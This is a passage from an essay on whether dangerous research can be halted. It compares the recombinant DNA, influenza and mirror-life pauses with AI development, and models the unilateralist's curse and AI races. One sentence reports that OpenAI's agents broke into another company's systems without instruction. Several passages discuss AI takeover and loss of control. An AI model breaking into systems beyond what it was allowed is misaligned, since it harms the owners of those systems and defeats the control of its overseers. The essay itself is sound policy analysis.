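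A skeptic like Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, would reject all of these estimates. But to put the risk below Compton's limit, he would have to be more than 99.9997 percent sure that AI will not kill everyone. The flawed-argument formula applies to him as much as to a physicist, and confident predictions about what computers will never do have often been wrong. By the same formula, anyone nearly certain of extinction ought to lower their estimate to allow for a mistake in their own reasoning.

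One objection is that this reasoning can make any wild fear seem serious. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging," after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises a reward, or threatens a harm, so vast that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems to oblige his victim to pay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer as long as those people know the subject and can describe how the disaster might happen.

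Few people have tried to say how much risk from AI would be acceptable. AI Impacts found one attempt by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 percent if, in return, people learned the answers to humanity's greatest questions. This is close to accepting the risk for the sake of curiosity. A 2 percent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths and is more than 6,000 times the risk that Compton reportedly accepted to build the atomic bomb. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times Aaronson's limit.

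## What happened when biologists halted their own research?

The physicists at Los Alamos, Brookhaven and CERN calculated the risk and went ahead. Biologists who feared a disaster have several times stopped work, although they had no way to calculate it. They stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and some with influenza in 2012. Since 2024 many biologists have been trying to prevent anyone from creating a kind of organism called mirror life.

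### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in some animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape the laboratory and harm people, and according to AI Impacts they talked him out of it.

Berg's restraint did not settle much by itself, because by 1973 other biologists had found an easier way to join DNA that any good molecular biology laboratory could soon use. The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on the danger, chaired by Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have, or that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, as Berg had meant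 to do. The moratorium had no fixed end and was to last until people understood the hazards better or could contain them.

The letter had no legal force, and plenty of biologists disagreed with it, but as far as anyone knows they all complied. The field was small and most people in it knew one another, which probably helped. They also relied on a few funders and journals, so a biologist who had done one of the experiments would have had trouble getting credit for it.

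In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar on the California coast to decide what to do next. The organizers invited twelve journalists, possibly because a closed meeting so soon after Watergate would have looked like a cover-up. The participants ended the seven-month moratorium, agreeing that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Some would require bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes would remain off limits.

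The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned the agreement into detailed rules in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Even so, in 1977 a San Francisco group racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to repeat the work with approved material. The rules did not bind private companies, though many agreed to follow them.

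The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed the rules until, by the early 1980s, they hardly affected most experiments. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible when they had no data. In 2015 he said the committee's members had believed that the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk." These remarks do not fit together well, since people who thought the risk was tiny cannot have overestimated it by much. Berg was recalling events from three or four decades earlier, and his memory of them may have changed between 2007 and 2015.

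James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. But the moratorium did little harm, and it was a reasonable precaution even though the feared dangers didn't materialize. Human insulin, the first drug made with recombinant DNA, went on sale in 1982. Even if the moratorium delayed it by seven months, diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

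In a comment on the EA Forum, Josh Thorsteinson objects that the moratorium did not stop the Soviet Union from splicing DNA in its secret biological weapons program. He gives no source, but the program certainly existed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its weapons work, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Part of the plan was to use genetic engineering to make better weapons. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had continued in violation of the treaty.

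It is less clear that Soviet scientists carried out the halted experiments while Western biologists waited. The Soviet genetic program was only getting started in 1974, and Soviet genetics was still recovering from the decades in which Stalin and Khrushchev backed the quack agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Soviet laboratories may have had little to stop during those seven months.

Berg's letter was also poorly suited to stopping Soviet weapons scientists. He and his colleagues were worried about accidents, whereas a weapons scientist wants a dangerous organism and does not need to publish. The Soviet case is good evidence that a voluntary moratorium among scientists who work openly does not bind those who work in secret, but it is weak evidence that the moratorium was a mistake, because the Soviet program would have been just as dangerous if Berg had gone ahead with his research.

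### Influenza

In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, separately produced bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Both men wanted to know whether a pandemic strain could arise naturally and what warning signs to look for. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

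In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause so that governments and scientists could discuss the problem. Few laboratories had the skills and secure facilities for this work, and the leading ones took part. The pause lasted about a year. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups both published their results during that time, so the pause delayed new experiments but did not stop others from learning about the old ones. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules, because they considered the work important for preparing for a pandemic.

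The next stop came from the government. In the summer of 2014, an American federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. That October, the government stopped funding new work expected to make influenza viruses, or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. This halted about 20 projects, some of which the NIH later allowed to resume. The government called this a pause, to last until it had a new policy, which took more than three years. In December 2017, officials lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals one by one. Some of the first they approved came from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

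Covid-19 made this a political fight because some people think the virus came from a laboratory and others think it came from wild or farmed animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend or review "dangerous gain-of-function research," meaning experiments that give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies.

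The permanent rules, set out in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), go much further than those of 2014. They are based on the view that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance." They deny federal money to seven kinds of experiment, whatever the pathogen, including any that might help it spread or evade the human immune system. An independent board will replace the funding agencies in judging doubtful cases, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the policy and noted that it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function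 Policy* (2026).

Many specialists dislike the policy. Infection Control Today reported that some argue the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. Huxiu quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, as saying that the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could be either too lax or too strict. The wording is so broad that researchers may not be able to tell in advance whether an experiment is allowed.

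The United States has no general laboratory safety law with penalties, and federal policy mostly doesn't cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The main exception is a program that controls who may hold certain germs and toxins. A company with its own money could therefore legally do some of the research that the NIH may no longer fund. The administration wants to close this gap but needs Congress to do so.

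The influenza researchers voluntarily paused their work for a year. They thought it might save lives, and it is hard to keep people from resuming work they believe in. After that year, whether the work stopped depended on who ran the government and what had recently gone wrong in a laboratory.

### An organism that nobody has made

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth consistently uses one form of each main building block, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms, some of which chemists can already make. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody builds them.

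The reasons for building mirror bacteria were never very strong. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond "satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions." Mirror bacteria might produce mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make good drugs, but chemists can make those molecules without the bacteria. This is about as close as serious research comes to using curiosity as its justification. Public funders still supported it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes a $4 million grant that the US National Science Foundation made in 2019 to a group hoping to design and build mirror cells, and funders in China and the European Union supported related work.

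In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, published a warning in *Science*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain the danger roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that normally comes before an immune response, and they did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.
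2. Ordinary bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them away. It might not clear away mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host.
3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. They could therefore build up in soil and water and keep reinfecting people, animals and plants.
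4. They would not starve, because some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those alone.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Although most of the researchers were skeptical of the danger at first, they concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not real.

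They also considered the kind of safeguard that the biologists at Asilomar had relied on. A laboratory could make its mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. But the bacteria might evolve to survive without the nutrient, or a technician might make a mistake. Once the dependent bacteria existed, somebody else could also fairly easily build a version without the dependence. Drugs would not solve the problem either, because nobody can treat every forest and field.

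They wanted to forbid only research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and the making of a complete mirror genome or a full working set of mirror proteins. Work on mirror molecules for medicine could continue, as could most research on building ordinary cells from scratch. Biologists had called for moratoriums before, for instance on human gene editing, but Evans (2025), in *Decision Points*, found this call notable because it was unequivocal and concerned something nobody can yet do.

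### Who is enforcing it

Early in 2025, fifty years after Berg's meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life following another meeting there, according to Think Global Health. Scientists writing in that publication knew of nobody who still aimed to make it. Some charitable funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not fund such work. That year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

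More official bodies took up the subject in 2026, mostly to give advice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the secretary-general, warned that the risk rises sharply once a mirror organism can copy itself, and called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before then. An international conference on mirror life met at the National University of Singapore on September 28, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The American policy of July 2026 has more force because a footnote adds mirror organisms to the research the government will not fund, but it does not apply to private laboratories or other countries.

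The same month, the think tank RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot wait and adjust the rules as they learn, because there may be few warning signs and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. They want the United States to work openly with China, and to promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects that somebody else is doing so. Such a promise makes more sense for mirror life than for most weapons, because a country that released mirror bacteria on an enemy would have no way to keep them off its own crops.

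Some people might still try to create mirror life. Kalra and colleagues mention scientists who don't believe the warnings or think they can control the risk, and governments that mistake mirror life for a usable weapon. BBC Science Focus adds "even just a curious scientist". However, according to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* in Issues in Science and Technology, somebody who wants to cause mass death cannot currently do all the expensive basic research alone. If that is right, respectable laboratories that hold back also hinder the others, who could otherwise copy their work.

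### Scientists who are not convinced

One expert quoted in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) did not take the threat seriously at all, because "no one's ever come close to making mirror life." Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, was more measured. He said that making it would require mirror versions of the enzymes, membranes and everything else in a cell, all working together, and that nobody knows whether the result would survive outside a laboratory.

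Adamala and colleagues thought that success was at least a decade away. That is a good reason not to panic, but a weak argument against a ban on creating the organism. If nobody is close, a ban would give up almost nothing now, and it will be harder to agree on one when some laboratory is a year from success. The wait may also be shorter than a decade, since advances in AI and synthetic biology are bringing mirror life closer, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

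Another objection is that mirror bacteria would do less harm than the warning claimed. The immunologists' association AAI (2025) reported a complaint by a Dr. Perrin that the warning had said too little about the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might help. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules could also make it harder for mirror bacteria to infect ordinary cells. These doubts are reasonable, because nobody has observed how a mirror bacterium behaves. But WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to work, and thinks new drugs could protect some people but probably not all the affected species. There is so little to gain from building the organism that doing so would be justified only if disaster were very unlikely.

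The hardest disagreement is over how much of the research leading toward a mirror organism should be stopped. Some scientists quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review feature of April 2026, think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research that could have medical benefits. The most difficult case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could produce mirror proteins for drugs, but it would also be a large step toward a mirror cell, and some scientists regard it as a red line, according to WHO. Banning it would mean giving up something useful, unlike banning the whole mirror bacterium.

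### Should AI researchers have done the same?

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (2026) says that biologists halted mirror-life research as soon as its dangers became clear. It calls this "conscience-led self-restraint" and asks why AI researchers have not done the same.

According to the WHO, scientists had talked informally about the dangers of mirror life for decades, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until building it began to look possible. There were early warnings about AI too. In 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing said that if intelligent machines were possible, people should at some stage expect them to take control. The biologists did better mainly because they examined the danger closely while mirror life was still at least a decade away.

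The biologists also had much less to give up than AI developers do. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and no government thought it would fall behind without them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for excavation. Recombinant DNA did promise profits, but not immediately. Genentech, which pioneered recombinant insulin, opened in 1976, the year after Asilomar, so the scientists who paused had no shareholders. Frontier AI developers have investors and expensive data centers, and Thorsteinson thinks these far greater incentives are one reason a voluntary moratorium on AI would fail.

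Profit may explain why AI companies have not stopped, but it does not show that they should continue. It bears on premise 4, that slowing is feasible, because lost sales make restraint harder to arrange. Premise 3, that no other reason for the present speed is good enough, depends on how much AI would help customers and patients. If AI does cure diseases, that is a benefit mirror life does not have, and the two cases differ morally as well as commercially.

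How close researchers are to success matters too. The mirror-life researchers stopped while a mirror bacterium was still a distant goal, and most could turn to closely related work. We don't know whether they would have stopped if one had been nearly finished. AI developers already have systems that people use every day, and each new model is a modest step beyond the last. For AI researchers, acting at the same stage as the biologists would have meant acting years ago, before there was much to sell.

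But stopping early would have held back AI safety researchers in a way it did not hold back the biologists. Adamala and colleagues could propose studying how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules and developing ways to detect mirror bacteria without building one. AI safety researchers, however, learn much of what they know by examining capable models, which is why Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early. That is a better reason for delaying a slowdown than the lack of any example of mirror life is for building one, but it no longer supports the case against slowing down now that capable models exist.

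The feared mechanism is easier to describe in biology. A mirror bacterium is dangerous because of a single property, its reversed molecules, and a chemist can tell whether a cell has it. Misalignment is much harder to detect, and researchers disagree about how capable a misaligned system would have to be before it could cause a catastrophe. The evidence about AI is better in one way, though. Skeptics can call mirror life speculative because nobody has seen a mirror bacterium infect anything, but OpenAI's agents did break into another company's systems without being told to.

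A clear mechanism also makes it easier to write a rule. "Do not build a mirror cell" is short, and most biologists would agree on what it forbids. The influenza rules have been harder to write because the dangerous property is a matter of degree. Many experiments might make a pathogen slightly more transmissible, so officials have spent more than a decade revising which ones the rules cover, and the latest version has included tuberculosis research that few people feared. A limit on AI capabilities would probably have the same problem, because greater capability makes a model both more useful and more dangerous.

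This affects how much useful work could continue. A drug company can develop mirror molecules without wanting to create a mirror bacterium. Under a limit on frontier training, people could keep using existing models, and researchers could keep building specialized systems, such as ones that design proteins. That would preserve many benefits, but the companies say the largest will come from more capable general systems, which the limit would hold back. Even so, a limit would give up fewer benefits than a ban on all AI, just as the ban on mirror bacteria gives up fewer than a ban on mirror chemistry would.

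"Self-restraint" is also harder for an AI researcher than for a biologist. Berg ran his own laboratory and could keep an experiment from happening there by deciding not to do it. An engineer at a frontier developer can resign, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, but the training run goes ahead. The employees who petitioned the US government about pacing in July 2026 were in a sense doing what Berg's committee did, but most of them lacked the authority to stop anything themselves.

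Influenza is therefore a closer precedent for AI than mirror life. The researchers believed that their work would save lives, the dangerous part was hard to separate from the useful part, and their own pause ended after a year. But when the US government wanted influenza research to stop, it could mostly rely on withholding funding. It cannot do that to companies funded by investors, so stopping frontier training would require a law or an agreement that the companies had reason to keep.

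## How does the number of actors affect whether research can be stopped?

The influenza pause of 2012 held for a year partly because so few laboratories could do the experiments. Research that many people can take up is harder to stop, and some simple arithmetic shows how much harder. Suppose that n laboratories could each do a dangerous experiment, and that each one independently goes ahead with probability p. They all hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

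P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each laboratory has an independent 5 percent chance of doing the experiment, the chance that at least one does it is about 23 percent for 5 laboratories, 64 percent for 20 and 92 percent for 50. For 50 laboratories to pose the same risk as 5, each would have to be about ten times less likely to go ahead. The risk also grows with time, because five laboratories that each reconsider once a year make 50 decisions in ten years. If the chance of going ahead is 5 percent each time, the overall chance is again about 92 percent.

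If 20 laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of going ahead and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. But researchers watch, copy and put pressure on one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance would stay at 5 percent however many joined them. Pressure from colleagues can also make every laboratory less likely to go ahead, as it probably did when biologists halted some recombinant DNA work in 1974. Competition can have the opposite effect, because a laboratory that hears that a rival has started may decide to start too. If competition raised each laboratory's chance from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one goes ahead would rise from 64 to 88 percent.

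The formula also matters most when one violation is enough to cause the disaster. That is a fair assumption for a mirror bacterium that spreads by itself, but many rules do a lot of good even when people occasionally break them.

### The unilateralist's curse

The formula doesn't specify why anyone goes ahead. The motive could be greed or curiosity, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the problem arises even if everyone wants only what is best for all.

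"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a case in which several people could each carry out a project alone. Each person estimates its value to the common good, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful, then the more people there are, the more likely it is that someone's error is large enough to make it look good. That person goes ahead even if everyone else judged correctly, so the one who most overrates the benefits decides for all. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

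In 1859, for example, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, as many other people could have done. He thought a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, the project's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent. The group is biased toward going ahead because only the highest estimate has any effect, even though each person's errors are as likely to be too low as too high.

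Bostrom and his colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, although sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. They can also adjust their own estimates. Someone who wants to go ahead and notices that nobody else has should ask what the others know, and demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for that benefit rises from 0 for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

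Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. If the five people in the example above voted, they would approve the harmful project only about 3 percent of the time, compared with a 58 percent chance that at least one of them would carry it out if they acted separately. But it is hard to say who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out the project leaves out people who thought it a bad idea and therefore never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier AI developers would leave out the same kind of people.

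The curse is less serious when the actors are less naive. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works out what careful people would do. Each would reason that their choice matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, and that this silence is some evidence against going ahead. But if everyone stayed silent for that reason, the silence would no longer be evidence, so each does best by acting on a favorable impression only some of the time. For 15 scientists deciding whether to publish a paper, each with a 75 percent chance of judging it correctly, that means about 15 percent of the time. By the model's formulas, a harmful paper would then be published about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they all followed their first impression and about 2 percent if they took a majority vote.

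### Would deference stop good projects?

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most of the officials with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had deferred to the majority, the public would not have learned how badly the war was going. Bostrom and his colleagues raise this case against their own rule of deference. They concede that, judged by history, the rule might not have made the world better, because so much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives this concession more weight than they do.

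They reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget those who failed, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also say that scholars in earlier centuries were too deferential for other reasons, so they benefited from a push toward independence. Scientists now win prizes for being first, which makes excessive deference less of a worry. These are reasonable replies, but the model also leaves out whether people can undo a mistake. Deference may have been bad advice for Galileo, but it is most valuable when a mistake can't be undone, as with the release of a mirror bacterium.

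The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block a project that needs everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Both forms of the curse make a moratorium harder to achieve. When many actors are capable of the dangerous research, the most optimistic one can start it, and if a moratorium requires unanimous agreement, the actor who thinks least of the idea can block it.

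Institutions often control the unilateralist's curse without anyone having to think about it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no such checks exist yet. He puts future AI in all three groups.

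### Messages to extraterrestrials

In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message toward a star cluster. The Nobel laureate Martin Ryle soon proposed forbidding such messages, in case somebody hostile received one. People have kept sending them, including an advertisement for Doritos in 2008.

Nobody knows whether sending messages to aliens is good, bad or pointless. According to AI Impacts, supporters say that aliens could probably detect Earth's ordinary radio signals anyway. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio engineer who sent several messages, argued in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that if every civilization only listens, none of them will hear anything. In HuffPost's *Sending Messages to ET*, a scientist at Berkeley who opposed transmitting gave as one reason that "Nobody elected us."

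Attempts to settle the dispute over sending messages to extraterrestrials have failed for about twenty years. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send them, but the academy never adopted it. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) called for a moratorium until there was an international consensus. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders, including Elon Musk, asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. Other people sent messages in 2016, 2017 and 2018.

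In June 2026, the International Academy of Astronautics updated its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, which asks astronomers who detect a signal not to reply until consultations through the United Nations have finished. But a footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, which are the only kind anyone has sent. The declaration also has no legal force, as *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* notes, although the committee's chair, Michael Garrett, expects his colleagues would advise against replying.

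This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. There is hardly any money in it and no country fears falling behind, yet restraint has failed, because a few enthusiasts with access to a transmitter can act without anyone's permission. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) considers a total ban impossible to enforce and expects that large projects may depend on wealthy individuals or companies. Experience will not settle the argument soon, since a message sent to a nearby star in 2017 arrives in 2030 and no reply could reach Earth before the 2040s. (The failure is also weak evidence about how people handle serious dangers, because many scientists think this one is negligible.)

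### One researcher in Shenzhen

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of two embryos and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. Doctors could already safely prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm, so the girls had little to gain from a procedure with unknown risks.

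Chinese rules prohibited creating gene-edited babies, and so did a norm that most scientists in the field accepted. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to create such babies before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. But gene editing was cheap by then, and many laboratories could have tried it. If there were 300 such laboratories, a single violation would mean that the norm failed even though more than 99 percent of them obeyed it.

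He Jiankui only partly fits the model of the curse. He seems to have believed he was helping, and he told a conference in Hong Kong that he was proud of the work. But he also hid it from people who would have objected, which someone honestly trying to serve the common good would have less reason to do.

The norm survived. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other researcher is publicly known to have followed his example before his release in 2022. Punishment after the fact was useful here because the harm was limited to a few children, but it would be useless if an experiment killed the people who would impose it.

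### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of rivals who want to finish first, a case that neither the formula nor the curse covers. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its safety level is the probability that all goes well, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster.

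A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level s. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The benefit and the added risk balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win anyway and so risks less by cutting safety, while the benefit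 of a small cut stays the same.

The table shows the results of the model's formulas when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and μ is 2, meaning capability matters somewhat more than cutting corners.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 33 percent | 67 percent |
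| Everyone's capability | The leader's margin, divided by e | 42 percent | 67 percent |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams do not know where they stand. Such teams can only weigh the average benefit of cutting corners, but two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in safety might decide the race. AI developers publish test results for each new model, so they are probably nearer to the bottom row than the top. Keeping results secret would also make it harder, though, for rivals to trust one another enough to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

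Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. If capability matters much more than cutting corners, a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. When μ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. But this happens only where the risk is already small, and the researchers' main advice is to encourage teams to merge and to reduce the enmity between them.

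The model is crude because it assumes that the race happens once, the first AI settles everything, and nobody can make an agreement. It also treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter rival, which seems wrong if the disaster would kill the team and everyone it knows.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a moratorium is hopeless often call the AI race a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Each cell of the table lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

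| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by stopping. Promises to stop do not help unless somebody can enforce them.

Now suppose that each actor would rather nobody raced than win the race alone, because the winner may lose control of what it builds.

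| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A should make the same choice it expects B to make, whether that is stopping or racing. With these numbers, stopping is better if A thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to stop. Either country can stop out of self-interest, but each needs some reason to believe the other will stop too.

With more players, it is harder for country A to believe that all the others will stop. Suppose the arrangement fails if any country races, and each rival is independently 90 percent likely to stop. With one rival, A can be 90 percent confident that it will stop, but with seven, the chance that they all stop is only 48 percent. A would then race, even though every country would prefer that nobody race.

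In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race to superintelligence resembles the second table, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race would invite war and loss of control, so states that care about survival should prefer to cooperate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, everyone suffers the catastrophe, so it cancels out of each side's comparison, and the fear of coming second drives both to race.

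The main disagreement is over whether a country that stops makes itself safer. If catastrophe is about as likely whoever builds the system, stopping makes a country no safer, so the danger gives it no selfish reason to stop. If racing makes catastrophe more likely, it has one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, American leaders may start the race they fear by announcing one.

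### When would states gain by stopping?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) examines when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. The model assumes that pausing is perfectly safe and that there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. In a catastrophe both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

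A state whose rival is pausing gains by pausing too if:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racer (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning if both do the same thing, and e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. B is the boost in speed from racing, which is smaller when nobody is sure how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. If the rival is racing, pausing pays only if:

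C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, at the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that the researchers plot, both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the contest. A smaller prize for winning also lowers them.

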